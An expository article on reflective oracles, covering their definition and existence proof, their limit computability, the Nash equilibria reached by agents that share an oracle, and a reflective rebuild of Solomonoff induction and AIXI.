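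Wyeth and colleagues note that two machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. This qualifies Leike and colleagues' remark that a reflective oracle completes machines that run other machines "in the same way", which the two conditions do not guarantee. For example, suppose one machine loops forever without querying the oracle, and a second machine only simulates the first. A construction in the appendix of Wyeth and colleagues' paper gives a reflective oracle with a cutoff of 0 for one machine and 1 for the other. A machine that needs another machine's completion should therefore query the oracle about that machine rather than run it.

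### Finding the cutoff by binary search

The oracle never returns a probability, only yes or no, but a machine can recover the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies. Suppose the cutoff in the last example is 0.4. The search begins in the middle of the interval from 0 to 1:

| Threshold $p$ | Answer | Remaining range for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
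| 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.40625 |

Ten queries narrow the range to less than a thousandth. The completed probability is thus estimable with the oracle's help.

If a threshold equals the cutoff, the answer can be random, but the search still approaches the cutoff. For example, if the cutoff is 0.375 and the third query returns 1, the search continues between 0.375 and 0.5. Every later answer is then 0, so the search approaches 0.375 from above. If the third query returns 0, the search approaches 0.375 from below.

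The search never runs the machine. It passes the machine's description to the oracle, so it makes no difference whether the machine would loop or would itself query the oracle about the program doing the search. Two players can therefore each query the oracle to predict the other's move, and both have an estimate after a fixed number of steps. If they simulated each other instead, neither simulation would ever finish. Simulation can at least approximate an ordinary machine's output probabilities from below, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method does not carry over to machines that query the oracle. A simulator can try both results of a coin toss and give each a weight of 1/2, but it lacks the weights for the two answers to an oracle call.

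The answers in the table, read downwards, are the binary digits of 0.4, which begin 0.01100. A procedure from the talk by Fallenstein and colleagues uses this to turn any machine into one that halts with probability 1. At each stage of the search, it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it queries the oracle at the current threshold, outputs the answer and stops. On tails, it moves to the next threshold. It stops at the first stage with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability $1/4+1/8+1/64+1/128+\cdots=0.4$. It goes through two stages on average. The new machine's output probabilities are exactly the old machine's completed probabilities, so an agent can use hypotheses that might loop without looping itself.

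The oracle avoids the liar paradox even when a machine uses this search to find its own cutoff and tries to do the opposite. Suppose the machine outputs 0 as soon as the range lies wholly above 1/2, and 1 as soon as it lies wholly below. If the cutoff were above 1/2, the machine would be certain to output 0, so its cutoff would have to be 0. If it were below 1/2, the machine would be certain to output 1, so its cutoff would have to be 1. Either case is a contradiction, so the cutoff is exactly 1/2. The range then always has 1/2 at one end, and the machine searches forever. To contradict the oracle, the machine would have to distinguish a cutoff of exactly 1/2 from one extremely close to it, which no finite number of queries can do.

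### One cutoff or a free region

Two definitions are in use, and they differ only for machines that may run forever. The stricter one gives each machine and input a single cutoff, and the oracle may randomize only there. Wyeth and colleagues call this a *step reflective oracle* and attribute it to *Reflective Oracles*. The main definition in that paper covers only machines that halt with certainty. The cutoff appears in the appendix, in an existence proof that also covers machines that may run forever. The looser definition, used in the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues, requires only the two conditions, so the oracle can choose separately at every threshold in the free region.

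Under the looser definition, an oracle asked about the machine with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5 could answer 0 from 0.3 up to 0.375, toss a fair coin at 0.375, answer 1 between 0.375 and 0.5, and answer 0 at 0.5. The first two steps of the search are as before. The third is a coin toss, and the search ends at 0.5 or 0.3 depending on the result. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability as the average search result over the oracle's random answers, which is 0.4 here. A single search no longer finds this number, but Wyeth and colleagues show how to obtain it in two stages. They build a machine that runs one such search and outputs 1 with the probability the search finds, so overall it outputs 1 with probability 0.4. This machine halts with certainty, so it has a unique cutoff, and a second search for this cutoff returns 0.4 every time.

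Both definitions therefore yield a proper probability measure. The looser one slightly simplifies the proof that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. The stricter one reduces completion to a single search and is easier to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs.

### Larger alphabets and separate types

With two outputs, the completed probability of 0 is one minus that of 1, so questions about a single symbol are enough. An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors has three actions. Suppose its policy outputs each of them with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. Queries now have to name a symbol as well, and the analogues of the two conditions allow each symbol a cutoff anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. If all three cutoffs were 0.2, they would sum to 0.6, and if all were 0.6, they would sum to 1.8. Neither is a probability distribution. Wyeth and colleagues therefore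 add the requirement that the cutoffs of all symbols sum to 1:

$$\sum_{\alpha} q_\alpha = 1, \qquad q_\alpha \ge \lambda_T^O(\alpha\mid x)\ \text{ for every symbol } \alpha$$

Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy this requirement, as do three cutoffs of 1/3. The requirement makes sense only if each symbol has a definite cutoff, so the extension builds on the stricter definition.

Larger alphabets are probably more a convenience than a necessity, because each action could instead be written as a string of bits. Three actions need two bits, which leaves one of the four strings unused, and if the policy loops, the oracle may complete it with that string. Assigning the unused string to one of the three actions would fix this. Wyeth and colleagues credit the extension to larger alphabets with making the proofs more rigorous and elegant.

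A similar problem arises with actions and percepts. Policies should output actions and environments should output percepts, but an oracle with a single alphabet for both could complete a looping policy's output with a percept. Using one oracle for actions and another for percepts doesn't solve this, because a policy has to query an oracle about its environment, which contains other agents whose policies also make queries. Each oracle would have to answer questions about machines that use the other one, but the definition covers only machines that use the same oracle.

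Wyeth and colleagues keep a single oracle and divide its symbols into *types*. The cutoffs must sum to 1 within each type, and the symbol in the query determines its type. The oracle treats an output of the wrong type like an endless run and redistributes its probability. Suppose a faulty robot controller outputs "left" with probability 0.5, "right" with probability 0.2 and the percept "ball" with probability 0.3. For queries about actions, the 0.3 counts as missing, so the cutoff for "left" lies between 0.5 and 0.8. For queries about percepts, the 0.7 on the two actions counts as missing instead. If the only other percept is "no ball", the cutoff for "ball" can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Types also allow each player in a game to have its own set of actions.

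## Why does such an oracle exist, and can it be computed?

The conditions on a reflective oracle depend on one another, because changing the answer to one query can change the output of every machine that makes that query. Finding an answer that works for a single contrary machine is easy, but the definition requires answers that work for all machines at once. *Reflective Oracles* proves that such answers exist, using a fixed-point theorem that gives no method for finding them. A year later, Leike and colleagues described a program whose estimates converge to a reflective oracle.

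### The existence proof

The proof works with two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *query*, gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second, *eval*, assigns each machine a probability of outputting 1. A machine here includes the contents of its tapes, so a half-finished computation counts as a separate machine. A *point* is any pair of these lists, even if the lists contradict each other.

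A map $f$ sends each point to the set of all points $(\text{query}',\text{eval}')$ that follow from it by these rules:

- For a machine $M$ and threshold $p$, $\text{query}'(M,p)$ is 1 if $\text{eval}(M)>p$ and 0 if $\text{eval}(M)<p$. If the two are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If $M$ halts at once with output 1 or 0, $\text{eval}'(M)$ equals that output. If it halts with any other output, $\text{eval}'(M)$ can be any number from 0 to 1.
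- If the first step of $M$ is an ordinary one that leads to a machine $N$, then $\text{eval}'(M)=\text{eval}(N)$.
- If the first step is a coin toss, $\text{eval}'(M)$ is the average of eval for the two machines that can result.
- If the first step is an oracle call, $\text{eval}'(M)$ is again an average over the two results, weighted by the answer probabilities in query.

A *fixed point* of $f$ is a point that belongs to its own image under $f$. At such a point, the oracle's answers are correct for the machines' outputs, and the machines produce those outputs when they receive these answers.

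Each rule refers only to the machine's state after one step, so the rules also cover machines that run forever. If a machine returns to its starting state after one step, its rule is $\text{eval}(M)=\text{eval}(M)$, which every number satisfies. A fixed point contains one such number, which is the machine's completion. In general, induction on the number of steps shows that $\text{eval}(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. Therefore $\text{eval}(M)$ can serve as the machine's cutoff, and every fixed point is a reflective oracle in the stricter sense, with a single cutoff for each machine and input.

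Applying the rules repeatedly does not always lead to a fixed point. One counterexample is the machine that queries the oracle about itself with threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 and $e$ the probability that the machine outputs 1, and treat the machine's whole run as one step. Starting from $(1,0)$, the rules take $(r,e)$ to $(0,0)$, then $(0,1)$, then $(1,1)$, and back to $(1,0)$. This cycle repeats forever and never reaches the fixed point, $(1/2,1/2)$.

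Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point without any such procedure. Kakutani proved it for points with finitely many coordinates, and Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to spaces like this one, where each point consists of infinitely many numbers. The theorem has three requirements:

1. **The space is compact and convex.** Convexity means that any weighted average of two points is also a point, which is true because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 stay in that range. Compactness here means that every sequence of points has a subsequence in which each number converges. An infinite product of closed intervals has this property.
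2. **Every image is non-empty, closed and convex.** Each rule either fixes one number of the new point or leaves it free between 0 and 1. The rules refer only to the old point, so they cannot conflict with one another.
3. **The graph of $f$ is closed.** Suppose a sequence of points converges, and a sequence of points chosen from their images also converges. The second limit must then lie in the image of the first. Averages are continuous, so only the jump in the oracle's answers from 0 to 1 could cause trouble. If $\text{eval}(M)$ is above $p$ in the limit, it is above $p$ from some stage on, so the answers are all 1 from then on and their limit is 1. If it equals $p$ in the limit, the answers can converge to any number, but the first rule permits any number there.

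The proof therefore depends on the oracle's freedom to randomize when the probability equals the threshold. If the first rule required a definite answer there, the graph would have a gap exactly where the contrary machine has its fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues use the same argument for machines with more than two outputs, replacing each machine's single number in eval with a list of probabilities that sum to 1.

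### From Nash equilibria to oracles

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. In his proof, a point consists of one policy for each player, and the map sends it to the players' best responses. A player with a single best action must take it, just as the oracle must give a definite answer when a machine's probability differs from the threshold. If several actions tie for best, the player can mix them in any proportion, and the oracle can likewise randomize its answer when the probability equals the threshold.

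For a finite set of queries, *Reflective Oracles* uses this similarity to construct an ordinary game in which every Nash equilibrium yields an oracle that is reflective on those queries. The construction requires that the machines in the set make only queries that are also in the set, and that each machine makes at most $B$ calls, for some fixed number $B$. A set of $n$ queries then leads to a game with $n(2B+1)$ players.

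For example, one machine queries the oracle about itself twice, with threshold 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Here $n=1$ and $B=2$, so the game has five players, each with the actions 0 and 1. The main player chooses 1 with probability $r$, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Two copy players represent the two independent calls. Each plays a variant of matching pennies against one of the two remaining players, and the payoffs force the copy player to choose 1 with probability $r$ in equilibrium.

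The main player receives the threshold, 1/2, for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives 1 unless both copies choose 1, in which case it receives 0. Its expected payoff from choosing 1 is therefore $1-r^2$, the probability that the machine outputs 1. If this payoff were above 1/2, the main player would always choose 1, so $r$ would be 1 and the payoff would be 0. If it were below 1/2, $r$ would be 0 and the payoff would be 1. So in equilibrium $1-r^2=1/2$ and $r=1/\sqrt2$, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

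Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute an oracle for a finite set of machines that each make a limited number of oracle calls. The machines' running time need not be limited. Agents like AIXI do not meet these restrictions, because their hypotheses include infinitely many machines, some of which make an unlimited number of calls.

### Approximating an oracle by search

The fixed-point proof did not show how hard it is to compute an oracle for all machines. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the completed probabilities might have been outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which puts it low in that hierarchy.

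Their program numbers all possible queries and builds answers in stages. A *$k$-partial oracle* assigns an answer probability to each of the first $k$ queries, chosen from the multiples of $2^{-k}$ between 0 and 1. For $k=1$ the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1, so there are three 1-partial oracles. There are 25 for $k=2$ and 729 for $k=3$. (Both papers give the number for $k=1$ as two, but this error does not affect the argument.)

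To test a $k$-partial oracle, the program runs each machine in the first $k$ queries for at most $k$ steps. If the machine calls the oracle on one of these queries and the assigned probability is $r$, the call returns 1 with probability $r-2^{-k}$ and 0 with probability $1-r-2^{-k}$, where negative values count as zero. With the remaining probability, the run stops without output. It also stops if the machine makes a query outside the first $k$. The program goes through all the coin tosses and oracle answers that can occur in $k$ steps and, for each output, adds up the probabilities of the runs that produce it.

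The resulting totals never exceed the true output probabilities, and they rise as $k$ grows. This rise depends on subtracting a margin of $2^{-k}$. The 2016 paper subtracts only half as much, which is too little to guarantee the rise, and Wyeth and colleagues correct this. A partial oracle passes the test if it satisfies the two reflectivity conditions for these totals. The test always finishes in finite time.

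If the contrary machine with threshold 1/2 finishes within $k$ steps and the partial oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, the total for output 0 is $r-2^{-k}$. When this total is above 1/2, the answer has to be 0, so no $r$ more than $2^{-k}$ above 1/2 can pass. The same argument for output 1 excludes every $r$ more than $2^{-k}$ below 1/2. For $k=3$, the values 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass, and for $k=10$ only 511/1024, 1/2 and 513/1024 do.

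A $(k+1)$-partial oracle *extends* a $k$-partial oracle if each answer probability on the first $k$ queries differs by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$ between the two. The partial oracles form a tree, except that one can extend more than one predecessor. The program starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes and repeatedly looks for an extension that also passes. When no extension passes, it goes back a level and tries another partial oracle.

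Suppose the contrary machine takes ten steps and its query is the first on the list. Up to $k=9$ any answer to that query passes, so the search may have kept the probability at 1. At $k=10$ the probability has to be close to 1/2, but one extension can change it by only 1/1024. If the probability is still 1 at $k=2$, later extensions can lower it by at most $1/8+1/16+\cdots=1/4$, so it never gets below 3/4. The search therefore has to go back to $k=2$ or earlier and choose a lower value there.

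### Why the search settles

Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions, so the search can change its choice at each level only finitely often. The choice at level 1 eventually stops changing, then the choice at level 2 does, and so on. This holds as long as the search does not run out of candidates, which would happen if every branch came to a dead end.

Leike and colleagues rule this out with the existence theorem, which guarantees that there is a reflective oracle. For each $k$, they round its answers to the first $k$ queries to the nearest multiples of $2^{-k}$. Each rounded version extends the one before. It also passes the test, because if a total is above the threshold, the true probability is too, so the oracle answers 1 with certainty and rounding does not change that answer. The rounded versions therefore form an infinite branch.

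Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, and Leike's thesis presents it as a new proof that reflective oracles exist. The program is explicit and does not use the existence theorem, but the proof that it succeeds relies on the non-constructive result from 2015.

Finite games would have been enough for this step, although neither paper uses them. Stopping the first $k$ machines after $k$ steps limits them to finitely many oracle calls, and a Nash equilibrium supplies an oracle for those calls. Rounding its answers gives a branch of length $k$. By König's lemma, a tree with branches of every finite length and finitely many choices at each level has an infinite branch.

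The search settles on a branch that leads to a reflective oracle. The answer to each query changes by smaller and smaller amounts, so it converges. If a machine outputs 1 with true probability above $p$, the totals eventually also rise above $p$, and from then on only the answer 1 passes. The same argument applies to output 0.

This is enough for the looser definition of a reflective oracle. To obtain a single cutoff for each machine and input, Wyeth and colleagues add conditions to the test. The answer probability must not rise as the threshold rises, and it may lie strictly between 0 and 1 for at most one threshold. For each symbol, the cutoff lies between the highest threshold with answer 1 and the lowest with answer 0. Summed over all symbols, the highest thresholds with answer 1 must total at most 1 and the lowest with answer 0 must total at least 1, so in the limit the cutoffs sum to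 exactly 1.

### What the approximation does not promise

The abstract of the 2016 paper states that its results "can be computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". This is true only in the sense of limit computability. The program's answers converge, but Leike and colleagues note that nobody knows how long it has to run before its answers are close to the final ones.

For example, if a contrary machine idles for a million steps before it queries the oracle, every answer to its query passes the test until $k$ reaches a million. An answer that has not changed for a long time may therefore still be completely wrong. The search is also too slow to be practical, since there are already $1025^{10}$, or about $10^{30}$, partial oracles at $k=10$.

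A better algorithm could be faster, but none could have a computable bound on its error. With such a bound, one could estimate the oracle by running the algorithm until the error was small enough, but no reflective oracle is estimable.

### Neither computable nor a halting oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. If one could, we could build a machine that estimates the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether this same machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine would output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. It tosses no coins and makes no oracle calls, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer the query with certainty too. A precision of 1/3 is enough to tell a probability of 0 from 1, so the machine would always output the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts reflectivity.

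A machine that only queries the oracle cannot produce this contradiction, because a query returns a single random bit. The machine in the proof has access to the probability the oracle uses to draw that bit.

Leike and colleagues use the same idea to show that reflective oracles cannot replace a halting oracle. Their corollary rules out a machine that, with every reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and below 1/2 for programs that do not. The proof assumes that such a machine exists and runs it with the limit-computable oracle $O$:

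1. A query to $O$ about this machine with threshold 1/2 reveals with certainty whether a given program halts. $O$ thus also serves as a halting oracle.
2. With a halting oracle, a machine can compute any limit-computable number to within 1/3. For each estimate in turn, it asks whether a program that searches for a later estimate more than 1/3 away would ever halt. Since the estimates converge, the answer is eventually no.
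3. The answers of $O$ are limit computable, so a machine can compute the answer of $O$ to a query about the machine itself, and then output the opposite. All the oracle calls it makes have certain answers, so its output is certain, and the contradiction is the same as before.

Although the oracle provides definite information about what machines output, Leike and colleagues explain that its random answers remove enough information to make halting undecidable. Completion also removes information, because the oracle can give the same answers about a machine that sometimes loops as about one that always halts.

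### How much the choice of oracle matters

The corollary's proof covers only reflective oracles that are limit computable. The corollary fails for some others, which can be used to determine which programs halt.

A machine that loops forever on every input and never queries the oracle can have any cutoff, and the cutoff can differ from input to input. Let the cutoff for input $n$ be 1 if the $n$th program halts and 0 if it does not. The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* can fix the answers to some queries in advance and find a fixed point for the rest. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the resulting oracle is reflective on all queries if the answers fixed in advance satisfy the conditions and concern machines that query the oracle only about one another. The looping machine meets this requirement because it makes no queries. A single query about this machine on input $n$, with threshold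 1/2, then decides whether the $n$th program halts, so this oracle cannot be limit computable.

The same method makes any probability measure over sequences computable with some reflective oracle. If the looping machine's cutoff after each string is the probability that the measure gives to the symbol 1, the machine's completion is exactly that measure. No single oracle can make every measure computable, because there are uncountably many measures but only countably many machines.

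Any theorem about "the" reflective oracle is therefore relative to a choice of oracle, and the results about several agents assume that those agents all use the same one.

### Between estimable and limit computable

Each limit-computable reflective oracle $O$ determines a class of measures, those that machines define when $O$ completes their outputs. Every estimable measure is in this class. A machine can draw symbols from such a measure without calling the oracle, so Wyeth and colleagues' result holds for every choice of $O$. Every measure in the class is limit computable, because the program that approximates $O$ yields estimates of each cutoff that converge to the right value.

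The class contains a mixture $\xi$ that dominates all its members, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* restates. The class is therefore larger than the set of estimable measures and smaller than the set of limit-computable ones.

If $\xi$ were estimable, a program could print a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which $\xi$ gives a probability of at most 2/3. The probability of this sequence under $\xi$ would shrink to zero, but dominance rules this out for any sequence that a program prints. So $\xi$ is in the class but is not estimable.

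We can apply the same rule to the converging estimates of $\xi$, switching to the other symbol whenever the estimate for the current choice rises above 2/3. Each choice changes only finitely often, so the sequence is limit computable. The mixture again assigns the sequence a probability that shrinks to zero, so it lies outside the class.

The class thus includes hypotheses that no program can compute to arbitrary precision, but all of them are limit computable. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that a near-optimal version of ordinary AIXI is also limit computable.

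Which measures the class contains depends on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues ask which measures are computable with every reflective oracle. All estimable measures are, and whether any others are is an open question.

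## What happens when agents that share an oracle play a single game?

If agents use the same reflective oracle to compare the outcomes of their actions, they play a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle determines which one. *Reflective Oracles* proves this for games that agents play only once. The agents know the rules, and they do not have to learn about one another because each can query the oracle about the programs the others run.

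A standard description of a game lists the players separately from everything else. The paper argues that real players are physical objects, like rocks or clouds, and aims to treat them as an ordinary part of each agent's environment. *Embedded Agency* also criticizes game theory for treating agents as special, and considers this almost as bad as AIXI's separation of agent and world.

Epistemic game theory already treats a choice in a game as essentially the same as any other decision under uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Reflective oracles add a way to derive a player's beliefs about the other players from those players' programs. Ordinary programs cannot always do this. The economist Ken Binmore, whom *Reflective Oracles* quotes, argued in 1987 that a universal Turing machine can predict an opponent from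 the opponent's full description, but not perfectly while also playing against it.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and agent 2 gets the reverse. Two deterministic programs playing this game could not both predict each other correctly, because whichever was going to lose would foresee the loss and show the other side.

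Now give both agents a reflective oracle and the following rules:

- Agent 1 asks whether agent 2 plays heads with probability above 1/2. It plays heads if the oracle answers 1 and tails if it answers 0.
- Agent 2 asks whether agent 1 plays heads with probability above 1/2. It plays tails if the oracle answers 1 and heads if it answers 0.

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play heads. If $h_2$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to agent 1, which would then always play heads. The oracle would therefore have to answer 1 to agent 2, so agent 2 would always play tails and $h_2$ would be 0. If $h_2$ were below 1/2, agent 1 would always play tails, agent 2 would always play heads, and $h_2$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $h_2=1/2$.

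Agent 2 must therefore get a random answer, which the oracle may give only if $h_1$ is also exactly 1/2. So both agents play heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle.

### Comparing two actions with one query

These rules are specific to matching pennies. For the general case, *Reflective Oracles* describes the environment by a program that simulates the world, including any agents in it, and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, the program first samples a hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and then simulates the world under that hypothesis. Let $W(a)$ be this program with the agent's own action replaced by $a$, and let the utility function $u$ give each outcome a value between 0 and 1.

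To choose between actions 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine $E$ that runs $W(1)$ and $W(0)$ once each and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}$$

and 0 otherwise. Averaged over everything that can happen in the two runs, the probability that $E$ outputs 1 is one half plus half the difference in expected utility. It is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and takes the action whose number the oracle returns.

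In the paper's example, action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15. If these amounts have utilities 1 and 0.75, $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(0.75-1+1)/2=0.375$. The oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the \$20.

The agent never has to run $E$, but running it would not cause an infinite regress, because each simulated agent only makes one oracle call and acts on the answer.

An agent can choose between two actions with a single oracle query, even when their expected utilities are tied. In a tie, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating both expected utilities by binary search and picking the larger does not deal with ties. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, the two actions are exactly tied, so an agent that kept searching until one was clearly better would never act.

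An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the next, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, the oracle could pick rock over paper half the time and the winner over scissors two times in three, which gives each action probability 1/3.

### Why the result is a Nash equilibrium

When several agents play, each agent $i$ has its own comparison machine, $E_i$, which varies that agent's action and runs the other agents' programs unchanged. The oracle must therefore return the better action and may randomize only if the two actions tie, which is also what a best response requires. *Reflective Oracles* concludes that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers these queries reflectively.

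The payoffs determine the probabilities. Suppose agent 1 now gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while agent 2's payoffs stay the same. Utilities have to lie between 0 and 1, so we halve agent 1's payoffs, which does not change its preferences. If action 1 is heads, the comparison machines output 1 with these probabilities:

$$E_1:\ \frac{h_2-\tfrac12(1-h_2)+1}{2}=\frac{1+3h_2}{4} \qquad\qquad E_2:\ \frac{(1-h_1)-h_1+1}{2}=1-h_1$$

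If $h_2$ were above 1/3, the probability for $E_1$ would be above 1/2, so agent 1 would always play heads. The probability for $E_2$ would then be 0, so agent 2 would always play tails and $h_2$ would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming $h_2$ is below 1/3 leads to a similar contradiction. So $h_2$ must be 1/3, and since agent 2 randomizes, $1-h_1$ must equal 1/2. The oracle therefore answers 1 to agent 1's query with probability 1/2 and to agent 2's query with probability 1/3. Agent 1's expected payoff, in the original units, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and agent 2's stays at 1/2.

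Although only agent 1's payoffs changed, it is agent 2 that behaves differently, while agent 1 plays as before. If agent 2 still played heads half the time, agent 1 would always play heads, and agent 2 could exploit this by always playing tails.

In classical game theory, it is hard to explain why agent 2 would play heads exactly a third of the time when both actions are equally good for it. With a reflective oracle, agent 2 asks which action is better and acts on the answer. The oracle's answers therefore determine the proportion, and 1/3 is the only probability with which the oracle can answer 1 without contradicting itself.

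The method works the same way when an agent is unsure whether it faces another player. In the original game, suppose agent 1 believes it has a 20% chance of facing a jammed machine that always shows heads and an 80% chance of facing agent 2. Its world program runs the jammed machine or agent 2's program with those probabilities. Agent 1's actions have equal expected payoffs when $0.2+0.8\,h_2=0.5$, so agent 2, if present, plays heads with probability 3/8. Agent 1 still makes a single query, and its method does not depend on which of the two counts as a player.

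Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many moves, in which each program constructs a best response to the others' programs. These policies are optimal even after histories that never occur in equilibrium. The agents still know one another's policies from the start, unlike agents that learn them during repeated play.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria. Suppose two friends each have to go to one of two cafés and cannot contact each other. If they meet at café A, each gets 1. If they meet at café B, each gets 1/4, and if they miss each other, both get 0. Let action 1 be going to A, and let $q$ be the probability that the other friend goes there. The comparison machine outputs 1 with probability $(q-\tfrac14(1-q)+1)/2=(3+5q)/8$. Three kinds of oracle are consistent with this:

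| Oracle's answer to each friend's query | Probability that the comparison machine outputs 1 | What the friends do | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | Both go to A | 1 |
| Always 0 | 3/8 | Both go to B | 1/4 |
| 1 with probability 1/5 | 1/2 | Each goes to A with probability 1/5 | 1/5 |

Only the oracle differs between rows; the friends' programs, payoffs and beliefs about the rules stay the same. With an oracle that always answers 0, they meet at the worse café. Both would prefer to meet at A, but going there alone would earn nothing. Their reasoning ensures that each responds optimally to the other, but it does not determine where they meet.

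According to *Reflective Oracles*, each Nash equilibrium of any such game with rational payoffs is produced by some reflective oracle. Fixing the answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities before applying the existence proof gives such an oracle. Many different oracles produce the same equilibrium, because a reflective oracle also answers infinitely many queries that have nothing to do with the game.

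The oracle thus acts like a convention that all players already follow. If one friend's oracle selected A and the other's selected B, they would fail to meet. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The EA Foundation notes that this game has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves and another in which both randomize. The drivers can crash if both randomize or if they follow different equilibria. A shared oracle keeps them on the same equilibrium, but it may select the one in which both randomize, so they could still crash.

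*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes a way to restrict the choice. Roughly, a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose answers are *Pareto optimal* for the agents involved, meaning that no other consistent set of answers would make one agent better off without making another worse off. With such an oracle, the friends would go to café A. A third party's preferences count only if the players' programs refer to it. The criterion does not settle Chicken, because switching between the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves always makes one of the drivers worse off. Garrabrant later stopped work on the series of posts about the idea because a coauthor was writing it up as a formal paper.

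*Reflective oracles and superationality* asks whether agents with reflective oracles can do better than a Nash equilibrium. Choosing a different oracle does not help them in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, defection earns 1/4 more than cooperation whatever the other agent does. If action 1 is defection, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability $(1/4+1)/2=5/8$, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 and both agents defect. They would need a different decision rule to cooperate.

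### Causal decisions and independent answers

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* follow *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. The paper gives the example of a robot in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The robot would simulate what happens if its decision-making component output 0, and then what happens if it output 1. The paper assumes that the agent has a program $W(a)$, which likewise sets the agent's output to $a$.

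The substitution changes only the agent's own action, so the other agents' policies stay the same in both simulations. This holds even for an exact copy of the agent, whose choice one might expect to change too.

The paper compares the oracle's conditions with *self-ratification*, an addition to causal decision theory that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice once the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals about the world. Suppose the players of matching pennies can predict each other accurately. If agent 1 chooses heads, this is evidence that agent 2 has predicted heads and will play tails, so agent 1 would rather have chosen tails. Neither heads nor tails is therefore self-ratifying, but tossing a fair coin is.

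A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to randomize independently, which they do because the paper assumes that separate oracle calls are independent. If each friend goes to A with probability 1/5, they meet there with probability 1/25, meet at B with probability 16/25, and miss each other with probability 8/25. If a single random draw decided for both, they would always meet, and each would expect $\tfrac15\cdot 1+\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac25$, twice as much as with independent draws. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Independent oracle calls rule it out, so the friends can be sure of meeting only if the oracle gives both a definite answer.

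## How is AIXI rebuilt so that its hypotheses include its equals?

AIXI combines a predictor with a rule for choosing actions, and both need more computing power than its hypotheses have. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues rebuilt both parts as machines that query a reflective oracle, and used all machines with access to that oracle as the hypotheses. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, the new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI can run on the same kind of machine as their hypotheses, so they can model worlds that contain reasoners as powerful as themselves.

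### Reflective Solomonoff induction

A hypothesis is now a machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next one. Since some of these machines loop, the predictor first converts each machine it uses into one that halts with probability 1, by the binary search that stops at a random stage. The converted machine $N$ outputs each bit with at least the probability that the original did. Given the data $x$, the predictor then does the following:

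1. It draws a machine at random, with probability equal to the machine's prior weight, and converts it.
2. It accepts the converted machine $N$ with the probability that $N$ would have produced $x$. Otherwise it returns to step 1.
3. It runs the accepted machine on $x$ and outputs the resulting bit.

Statisticians call this method rejection sampling. A simple way to do the second step is to run $N$ on each initial part of $x$ and reject $N$ at its first wrong bit.

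Suppose the prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a two-headed coin, and the data are three heads. In each round, the predictor draws and accepts the fair coin with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac1{16}$, and the two-headed coin with probability $\tfrac12$. The accepted machine is the fair coin with probability 1/9 and the two-headed coin with probability 8/9, as Bayes' rule requires. The predictor then outputs heads with probability $\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac89=\tfrac{17}{18}$. It returns only a random bit, but any machine can find the probability of heads by querying the oracle about the predictor.

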